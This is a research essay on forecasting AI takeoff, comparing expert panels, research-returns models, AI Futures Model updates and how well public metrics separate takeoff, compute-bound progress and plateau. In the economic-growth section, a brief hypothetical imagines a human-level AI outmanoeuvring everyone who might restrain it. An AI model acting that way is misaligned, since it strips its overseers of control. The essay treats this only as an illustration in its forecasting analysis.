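FRI now surveys a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts about AI. One question covers three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

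The LEAP forecasts differ slightly from prior probabilities of the scenarios. In the wording that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The 23% is therefore the probability that a panellist picked at random will choose "rapid". A reader of the launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected that it misreported such figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. The difference matters because an expert who is certain that 2030 will be a borderline case, on which the panel will split, can give the same answers as one who has no idea which of three clear-cut worlds is coming.

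Like the appliedAI Institute's projections, FRI's pictures differ in speed but not in cause, so FRI would have to ask about causes before forecasters' answers could serve as priors for the scenarios in this report.

Other LEAP questions ask for likelihoods directly, so they need no inversion. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. A likelihood ratio also requires the same forecast under slow or moderate progress, and 2040 is far too late for a warning.

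The 2025 figures are probably out of date. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists who had answered the same question nine months earlier raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. The median expert forecast that the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, but METR published a reading of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

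### When all the forecasters share a bias

Other forecasts missed too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts against events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, a LEAP panellist, expected faster progress than most but still underestimated it. The table adds the experts' coding forecast from FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

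| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming tasks | 14% in 2026 (median expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

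Forecasters were underestimating AI progress before Todd's 18 months. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in its 2022 tournament did so, superforecasters most of all. But not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Many of the misses probably have a common cause. Todd's early forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and anyone who hedged this way would have been too low on many benchmarks at once.

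A bias shared by the forecasts for both scenarios distorts likelihood ratios in a predictable direction. Suppose an index is normally distributed in each scenario, with an average one standard deviation higher in a takeoff than under compute-bound progress. Forecasters get this difference right but place both averages one standard deviation too low. The signpost is a reading above the true compute-bound average.

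| | Forecasters' likelihoods | True likelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in a takeoff | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Yes, under compute-bound progress | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ratio of a yes | 3.2 for takeoff | 1.7 for takeoff |
| Ratio of a no | 1.7 against takeoff | 3.2 against takeoff |

The forecasters would treat ordinary compute-bound progress as a sign of takeoff, and would learn too little from a disappointing reading. After five independent yeses, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 310, when the true figure is 13. Asking more experts wouldn't help, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between people.

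The distortion would be different if forecasters underestimated progress in only one scenario. If that scenario were a takeoff, their likelihood ratio for a yes would be too low. We can't tell from Todd's scores whether they underestimate progress in one scenario or both, because most of the scores are for unconditional forecasts.

Organisers could measure a panel's errors using conditional forecasts on short-range questions. A panel might forecast next year's best ECI score twice, once assuming that the world's AI computing capacity grows less than 2.5-fold and once assuming that it grows more. At the end of the year, the organisers would score the forecast whose condition was met and void the other. After a few dozen such questions, they would know the typical error under each condition and could adjust the panel's later forecasts to correct for it. In the example above, moving both averages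 up by one standard deviation would lower the likelihood ratio of a yes from 3.2 to the correct 1.7.

The correction has to be updated as forecasters improve. Todd's own forecasts improved after the end of 2025, so adding the full error from early 2025 to his later forecasts would overshoot.

Long-range forecasts are harder to score. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction conditional on each of four indicators from FRI's study, but the series stays open until 2100. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their participants once the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they update as they said they would. That would test how well people predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are right. If no takeoff begins, nobody will be able to score the forecasts of what one would look like, so those likelihoods have to rest partly on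 models of how a takeoff would work.

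## Deriving observable predictions from takeoff and timeline models

A model of AI research turns assumptions about what goes into research into predictions of what comes out. It can therefore supply likelihoods for events that no forecaster has any experience of. Most current models share one equation, which their builders took from economists' work on research in general:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ

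A is the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. K is research compute, L is research labour, and F combines them into total research effort. λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's results. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a larger β means each further improvement takes more effort. θ only sets the units.

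The feedback comes in through labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and write labour as

L = H + A × K_run / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_run is the compute available for running AI, and c is the compute one AI researcher needs at the start. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

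### The two deciding parameters

The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research effort. If r is 1, each doubling of cumulative research input doubles software efficiency, and if r is 2, each doubling of input quadruples efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, labour can stand in for compute, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. With β at 0.4, r is 1.5, so the second doubling takes 10.4 months and the eleventh takes three months. With β at 0.6, r is 1 and every doubling takes a year. With β at 0.8, r is 0.75, and the eleventh doubling takes four years.

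The other parameter is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and if it is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in each case, assuming hardware and human labour are fixed. In the table, γ is the weight of compute in research effort.

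| Elasticity σ | Condition for takeoff on fixed hardware | Effect of adding AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 | Research effort rises without limit |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × r above 1 | Research effort rises without limit, but more slowly |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find | Research effort approaches a ceiling set by compute |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. If σ is below 1 and research compute keeps growing, software efficiency eventually grows at r times the growth rate of compute. Progress is then gradual and compute-bound. One testable prediction is that if the growth rate of research compute halves, the growth rate of software efficiency should eventually halve too.

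The ceiling can still be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case in which σ is about 0.83 and unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, which would feel like a takeoff to anyone living through it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay objects that this figure depends on the starting point. If a company had today's chips but only one slow researcher, the same calculation would cap progress at about 30 times that researcher's pace. The ceiling therefore depends on whether companies are already short of labour or of compute.

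Better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs as well as increase the number of researchers. Both inputs would then grow together, and complementarity would no longer stop the loop. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to keep up with the size of the largest models, because better software then increases the models' effective size as fast as it reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size.

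No value of r or σ gives a plateau. With r below 1, progress on fixed hardware keeps slowing but never stops. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, attributes this to the simple form of the equation, and gets a ceiling by subtracting a term that starts small and grows with A. The modeller has to decide where that ceiling is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, assumes that efficiency can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. These models can give likelihoods for a takeoff and for compute-bound progress, but their likelihoods for a plateau are only as reliable as the modeller's guess about the ceiling.

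### Estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 company-years in all. Their first version follows directly from the definition:

log(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and compute look like strong substitutes.

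The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so the relevant input is the number of such experiments a company can run. That number is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

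The first estimate allows a takeoff and the second nearly rules it out, but the data are too weak to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second estimate depends on how the number of frontier experiments changed, but a fixed ratio assumes that it never did. The ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (it accounts for 98% of the variation) is little evidence that the estimate is right. The first estimate uses better data but is sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Under Whitfill and Wu's alternative calculation, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which crosses the threshold for a takeoff, although they describe the results as qualitatively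 similar.

Estimates of r are no more certain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency (1.1 a year, in natural logarithms) by a weighted average of the growth of OpenAI's compute spending (1.3) and staff (0.85). With two-thirds of the weight on compute, r is about 0.96. Using the number of published papers as the input instead gives a central estimate above 1 for language models. But if σ is exactly 1, fixed hardware divides every estimate by three, and all the central values fall below 1.

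Better accounts from the companies would help. The most useful would be yearly figures that separate research compute from training compute and research staff from other staff. Ho and Whitfill think we can learn little more from existing data, and they call for experiments. One would randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found nearly as much, σ would have to be high. Another would test whether methods found in small training runs still work in large ones. A third would measure how much apparent software progress comes from better training data. If most of it does, an explosion is less likely.

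Ho and Whitfill concede that experiments won't settle the question. Testing a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations have that much. The results would also describe today's research, while the models apply the equation to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

### From a model to a signpost

Early takeoff models were not designed to produce indicators. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In his model, capability depended on effective compute, and the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* show feedback through investment, cheaper hardware and AI research. As Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains,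 the model gave the length of a takeoff in years, in place of the vague labels "fast" and "slow". That length can be checked only once the takeoff is over, so a modeller who wants indicators has to record what the model implies along the way.

The modeller first sets a range of parameter values for each scenario, then draws many sets of values from each range, runs the model on every set, and records what an observer would measure at each date, including measurement error. This gives a distribution of readings for each scenario and date. If the distributions separate early enough to be useful, the observable can serve as a signpost, with its date and threshold taken from the point of separation. If the distributions continue to overlap, the modeller should drop the observable.

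The three cases in the worked example show how late the predictions can diverge. The table gives software efficiency as a multiple of its starting value. The last column gives the expected weight of evidence for acceleration over steady growth, assuming that growth is in fact accelerating and the typical measurement error is a factor of two.

| Years | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.75 | Expected weight (decibans) |
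|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 8 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 38 | 16 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 183 | 32 | 16.1 | 13.7 |

For the first three years, an outsider who measured efficiency this roughly would learn almost nothing about whether progress was explosive. By the time the evidence was strong, efficiency would have risen 183-fold. Reducing the measurement error to 20% would give 9.4 decibans after three years, so better measurement could bring the warning forward by more than a year. In practice, the scenarios would take longer to tell apart, because each would cover a range of values for r instead of one.

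Some observables overlap because of how the model calculates them. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, maintains one of the most detailed timeline models. In that model, the Epoch Capabilities Index is a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, and AI company revenue is an exponential function of the index. Both therefore depend only on effective compute, so a modeller could tell without running a simulation that they won't help distinguish takeoff from compute-bound progress.

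Researchers can also use a model to rank measurements that nobody has made yet. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits AI progress into the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for a software-driven explosion. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. Taking on new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads a fixed stock of chips over more and more work.

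Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from the published ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. The average returns are close to the threshold for efficiency, with a baseline estimate of 1.07, and well above it for capability, at 3.45.

| Input | Share of uncertainty about an explosion that knowing it would remove |
|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency at a fixed level of performance | 45% |
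| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| Spread of research tasks across different lengths | 2% |
| Substitutability between research tasks | 2% |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 1% |
| Growth of the time horizon | Less than 1% |

An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but it occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth. Knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon, one of the most closely watched figures in AI, would hardly help, because researchers already know it fairly precisely and the capability condition usually holds anyway. This ranking depends on the model. Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, so it can't show how valuable measuring σ for experiments would be.

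### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI speeds up coding and the choice of experiments, and how that speeds up AI progress. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasting model relied on METR's time horizon at the time, and one reason for the change was new data, including the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Another reason was that Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Opus 4.6 therefore shortened the forecast twice, which is justified only to the extent that it impressed Kokotajlo in ways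 its time horizon did not capture.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to date the milestone. One uses revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over working without AI, and thought the gain doubled every five months. An Automated Coder would need an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. That is 4.2 doublings away, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain doubled every 3.5 months, as a correction of Anthropic's staff surveys suggests, the date would be late 2027.

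The three forecasters shared a model but disagreed widely about its inputs and about how far to trust it. These are their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder in August, on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

| Forecaster | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
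| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because time horizon, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because one person guessed the parameters for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland and Halstead moved the model's dates later to allow for mistakes they had not found. An earlier model had given Lifland a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland moved it to 2030, and by August the later date looked like the better forecast.

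METR's report on Anthropic then estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as its historical rate and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

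Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges but threw out every run that did not match the new figure. The remaining runs gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

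### When filtering is sound

Discarding runs in this way applies Bayes' theorem by simulation. The initial runs represent the prior, and parameter values that often produce the observed reading are more common among the remaining runs, in the proportion the theorem requires. A prior probability of 4% is not in itself a reason to avoid updating on a reading.

The filter has to allow for measurement error. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so runs with an AI-driven speed-up of 1.4 should have kept some weight. The rarer the reading is under the model, the more this matters. Suppose the model is right and gives a 4% chance that the true speed-up reaches 1.7, but there is also a 10% chance that the true speed-up is smaller and the estimate still reaches 1.7. The estimate would then reach 1.7 in about 14% of cases. The true speed-up would have reached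 1.7 in only 29% of those, so a strict filter would keep the wrong runs most of the time.

The reading should also be as close as possible to what somebody measured. The 1.7 depends on METR's rough division of the acceleration between AI and other causes, and Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, attributes much more of it to growth in experimental compute. The AI Futures Model uses a fixed projection of compute growth, so it can't be used to compare the two explanations. It would be better to filter on the total speed-up, using a model in which both AI labour and experimental compute can vary between runs.

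A modeller can also check the surviving runs against readings that the filter did not use. Lifland and colleagues did something close to this when they added an estimated speed-up of 1.2 for May 2026. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the gain from AI doubled about every 3.3 months, which is fast. But the runs that matched only the November figure had typically grown even faster, and requiring both figures made the forecast later. The February date therefore came partly from runs whose recent growth was implausibly fast.

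### When a surprise condemns the model

How much a surprising reading counts against a model depends on what else could explain it. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the model's structure was seriously wrong, and a 25% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 if it was. (Both figures are invented.) If the reading had a 4% chance under the model, the probability that the structure is wrong rises to 41%. If it had a 0.4% chance, the probability rises to 87%. By this reckoning, the METR figure seriously weakens the case for the AI Futures Model without refuting it, and the filtered median deserves perhaps half the weight in an overall forecast.

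A modeller in this position can't rely on filtering alone, because the surviving runs come from the edge of the parameter ranges, where the forecasters had least reason to choose one value over another. In the median surviving run, AI had already matched a median human researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026. If that is false, the runs produced the right speed-up for the wrong reason, and their predictions for 2027 are of little use.

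Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong and looked for the cause in its parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusions. They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent rate of progress gives July or September 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. Overall, they think it will probably arrive in 2027, which is less extreme than the filtered median. Most of these methods extend recent trends at one company, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

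An AI-driven speed-up that was less than 4% likely in the most aggressive model can still be evidence for a takeoff, because it was presumably even less likely under compute-bound progress. A residual scenario, which covers outcomes that fit neither of these, may gain more probability than either.

Filtering also leaves parts of the model untested if the reading has no bearing on them. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI gets better at two kinds of research judgement. One is telling whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which AI can learn from results. The other is telling whether a good test score reflects real value, which is much harder to supervise. If both kinds of judgement improve at the AI Futures Model's rate, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027. If the second improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives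 in February 2029. METR's speed-up figure does little to settle which rate is right, and a separate test of AI's judgement on research without a clear score would be a better indicator.

### One ability, two curves

Takeoff models lead people to look for a curve that bends upwards towards the vertical. Ord shows that the curve's shape can depend on the choice of measure. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of its tasks today and its failure rate falls by two percentage points a year.

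| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Average number of tasks per failure | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 | Infinite |

The same system's success rate rises in a straight line until it reaches 100%, while its number of tasks per failure accelerates to infinity. The infinite value in year 5 means only that the AI has stopped making mistakes on this kind of task, and it may still be poor at everything else.

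Ord thinks that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the second measure. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. The time horizon trend could therefore bend upward in a takeoff, but also under compute-bound progress if models were eliminating their last errors on a narrow set of tasks.

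Two measures can rise without limit and still have different shapes. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in strength. The AI Futures Model treats the Epoch Capabilities Index as logarithmic too, so linear growth in the index means exponential growth in effective compute. "Faster than exponential" therefore means little without a stated scale. Whether growth reaches infinity by a finite date depends less on the scale, because if a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm. But no one can determine this from a limited stretch of data. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but if that pattern continued, the quantity would still be finite at every date.

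The growth rate need not keep rising throughout a takeoff. If AI made research exactly ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, but exponential growth would remain exponential, only steeper. Ord's outline of an explosion has exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration, then exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a levelling off. Someone who looked only at the third phase could mistake it for ordinary compute-bound progress.

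Signposts can avoid part of this problem by fixing a level of performance and measuring the compute needed to reach it. For example, matching a given chess program takes the same compute whether one describes its skill by rating or by strength. This is another reason to track efficiency this way, although the result still depends on which tasks set the level.

Ord prefers to use generation time, the time between one AI and the better AI it helps to build. The example with r at 1.5 reaches infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, but only because the equation lets each improvement take effect at once. In practice, a company has to train a new model first. If each round takes at least a fixed minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential but can't become infinite by any date. The AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August, and the model's takeoffs became somewhat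 slower.

Generation time is measured in days or months rather than on an arbitrary scale, and it should fall considerably in a software-driven takeoff. There is less reason to expect such a fall if compute limits progress, although companies could also shorten their training runs by using more chips at once. Ord suggests that regulators require AI companies to report generation time separately for the initial training on large amounts of data and for the reinforcement learning that follows.

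## Popular measures that fit every scenario

Outsiders can't yet look up a company's generation time, so most arguments about the future of AI rely on figures that are already public. Seven come up constantly: benchmark records, data-centre spending, AI company revenue, business adoption, the share of code that AI writes, published dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and economic growth.

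### Seven measures over the next year

The table expresses each measure as a reading for the end of 2027. The likelihoods are illustrative and assume that a plateau would begin in early 2027, because one that began in 2028 would hardly affect next year's figures.

| Reading by the end of 2027 | Takeoff | Compute-bound | Plateau | Takeoff over compute-bound | Takeoff over plateau | Compute-bound over plateau |
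|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Four largest spenders invest more than in 2026 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue at least doubles | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic has over 20,000 large customers | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AI writes at least 90% of Anthropic's code | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
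| Forecasters still expect an Automated Coder before 2032 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| World output grows by less than 5% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |

None of the seven measures separates takeoff from compute-bound progress. If all seven readings were observed and were independent, their combined likelihood ratio for takeoff over compute-bound progress would be only 1.3, compared with 4 for a rise in indicator A alone. The combined ratio for takeoff over plateau would be 7.5. The probability of takeoff would rise from 30% to 42% and that of compute-bound progress from 50% to 54%, while that of a plateau would fall from 20% to 4%. Takeoff would therefore gain mainly because a plateau had become unlikely. This calculation overstates the evidence because revenue, adoption and spending tend to rise together, so the readings are not independent.

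The benchmark record stands at 174, and a new record would be routine. A full year without one would favor plateau over takeoff by 30 to 1, although progress can seem to have stalled when it hasn't if models already score close to the test's maximum.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Past decisions will determine much of next year's spending. Anthropic alone has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due within a year, and under some contracts Anthropic must pay for capacity whether or not it uses it.

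A fall in spending would also be hard to interpret. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers were late, while its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

Revenue is a better indicator, but it only helps to test for a plateau. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's run rate reached $81 billion by the end of October, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion in November, for a total of roughly $150 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so its run rate is plausible. But revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while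 even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing models (You and Bye, 2026).

This weakness is worse in adoption figures. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue, and about 250 brought in at least $10 million. These numbers could rise for years in any of the three scenarios as companies learn to use today's models.

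The share of code written by AI is already about 90% at Anthropic. It can't rise much further, so it could not register an acceleration, and it reveals little about how much faster the work gets done. Google DeepMind, for example, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress although AI wrote most of its production code. Estimates of the speed-up itself vary widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study in which AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, and an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 with an average answer of four times. (METR thought its own figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.)

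Published forecast dates are less informative than they look. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's three forecasters had median dates for an Automated Coder between November 2027 and January 2030. If those dates move earlier next year, the cause will probably be new data on time horizons, coding uplift or revenue. For anyone who has already updated on those data, the new dates will have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same forecasters publish a better measure, the pace of events relative to their scenario *AI 2027*, which they put at 70–90% of the predicted pace. Over the next year, that figure should rise in a takeoff and fall sharply in a plateau.

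### Economic growth

The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue in August was about 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled in a year and every extra dollar were new output, world output would be about 0.2% larger. World economic growth in 2027 will therefore look much the same in all three scenarios.

Waiting longer might not solve the problem. Faster growth and people losing most of their ability to steer AI are both effects of more capable AI, and there is no strong reason to expect faster growth to come first. Raising output across the whole economy requires building factories and robots, changing established firms, and making AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. But gaining decisive political or military power might take only one very capable system, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run.

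One common definition calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Two hypothetical examples show how this can mislead. In the first, a government takes over a country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour. The AI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might restrain it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, so growth picks up gradually and the takeoff counts as slow. In the second, AI improves over many years, with plenty of warning, but firms take years to deploy it. By the time they do, much better systems exist, so annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% and the takeoff counts as fast.

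Growth can also arrive early when AI progress is slow. Under compute-bound progress, or even in a plateau, the economy could speed up because firms had learned to use models that were several years old.

European expansion is a partial precedent. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until about 1850.

A world average can hide where growth begins. Britain's population, a rough stand-in for its output, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population grew by 0.09% and 0.18% a year over the same periods. Someone watching Britain would have had reason to suspect something unusual by 1700, although they might have put some of the growth down to recovery from the plague.

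The equivalent today is to watch the AI industry instead of GDP. You and Bye calculate that if the leading companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years. Either that growth slows by then or AI reshapes the economy, and the first signs should appear in revenue long before they appear in GDP. Share prices react faster than revenue, but they also reflect everything else a company does. In October 2026, Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% in a day, partly because its search business had slowed, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled.

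Economic data is therefore still a way to detect a plateau. It doesn't help much to distinguish a takeoff from compute-bound progress, because revenue could triple each year for several years in either scenario. A company in a takeoff might even sell less if it kept its chips for its own research.

### Making weak measures stronger

Some of these measures, such as revenue, become useful after a simple change. Revenue is likely to rise in every scenario, so a forecaster should set a threshold for its growth rate. The probability that combined revenue at least triples in 2027 might be 0.50 in a takeoff, 0.30 under compute-bound progress and 0.05 in a plateau. Such growth would favour takeoff over plateau by 10 to 1 and compute-bound progress over plateau by 6 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in each case for a doubling. Tripling would still favour takeoff over compute-bound progress by only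 1.7 to 1.

Separating those two scenarios usually requires taking compute into account. Suppose that, with methods held fixed, ten times as much training compute adds 8 points to the best ECI score. The recent 5.3-fold annual growth in training compute then accounts for about 6 of the 14 points that the best score gains each year, and better methods account for the other 8. Suppose also that methods would still add 8 points on average in 2027 under compute-bound progress but 12 in a takeoff, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both. Compute's contribution averages 6 points in both scenarios, with a standard deviation of 3, because some years bring much larger training runs than others. Outsiders can estimate that contribution with a typical error of 1 point. (All these figures are invented except the 5.3 and the 14.)

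| | Whole gain in score | Gain left after subtracting compute's part |
|---|---|---|
| Average in a takeoff | 18 points | 12 points |
| Average under compute-bound progress | 14 points | 8 points |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Expected weight for takeoff, if it is true | 2.7 decibans | 6.9 decibans |

The averages are 4 points apart in both columns. The subtraction removes most of the variation that comes from the size of training runs, which more than doubles the expected weight of evidence.

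Adjusting for training compute can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the best score rises by 18 points in 2027, the average for a takeoff. Taken alone, that gain favours takeoff over compute-bound progress by 1.9 to 1. But if one company used 18 times as much training compute as before, the extra compute explains about 10 of those points, and the remaining 8 favour compute-bound progress by 5 to 1.

Subtracting compute's contribution helps only if the error in estimating it is smaller than its natural variation. Here the break-even error is 3 points, which corresponds to misjudging training compute by a factor of about 2.4. If company secrecy made outside estimates worse than that, the plain score would be the better indicator. The calculation also leaves out research compute, so a surge in experiments could still be mistaken for a takeoff.

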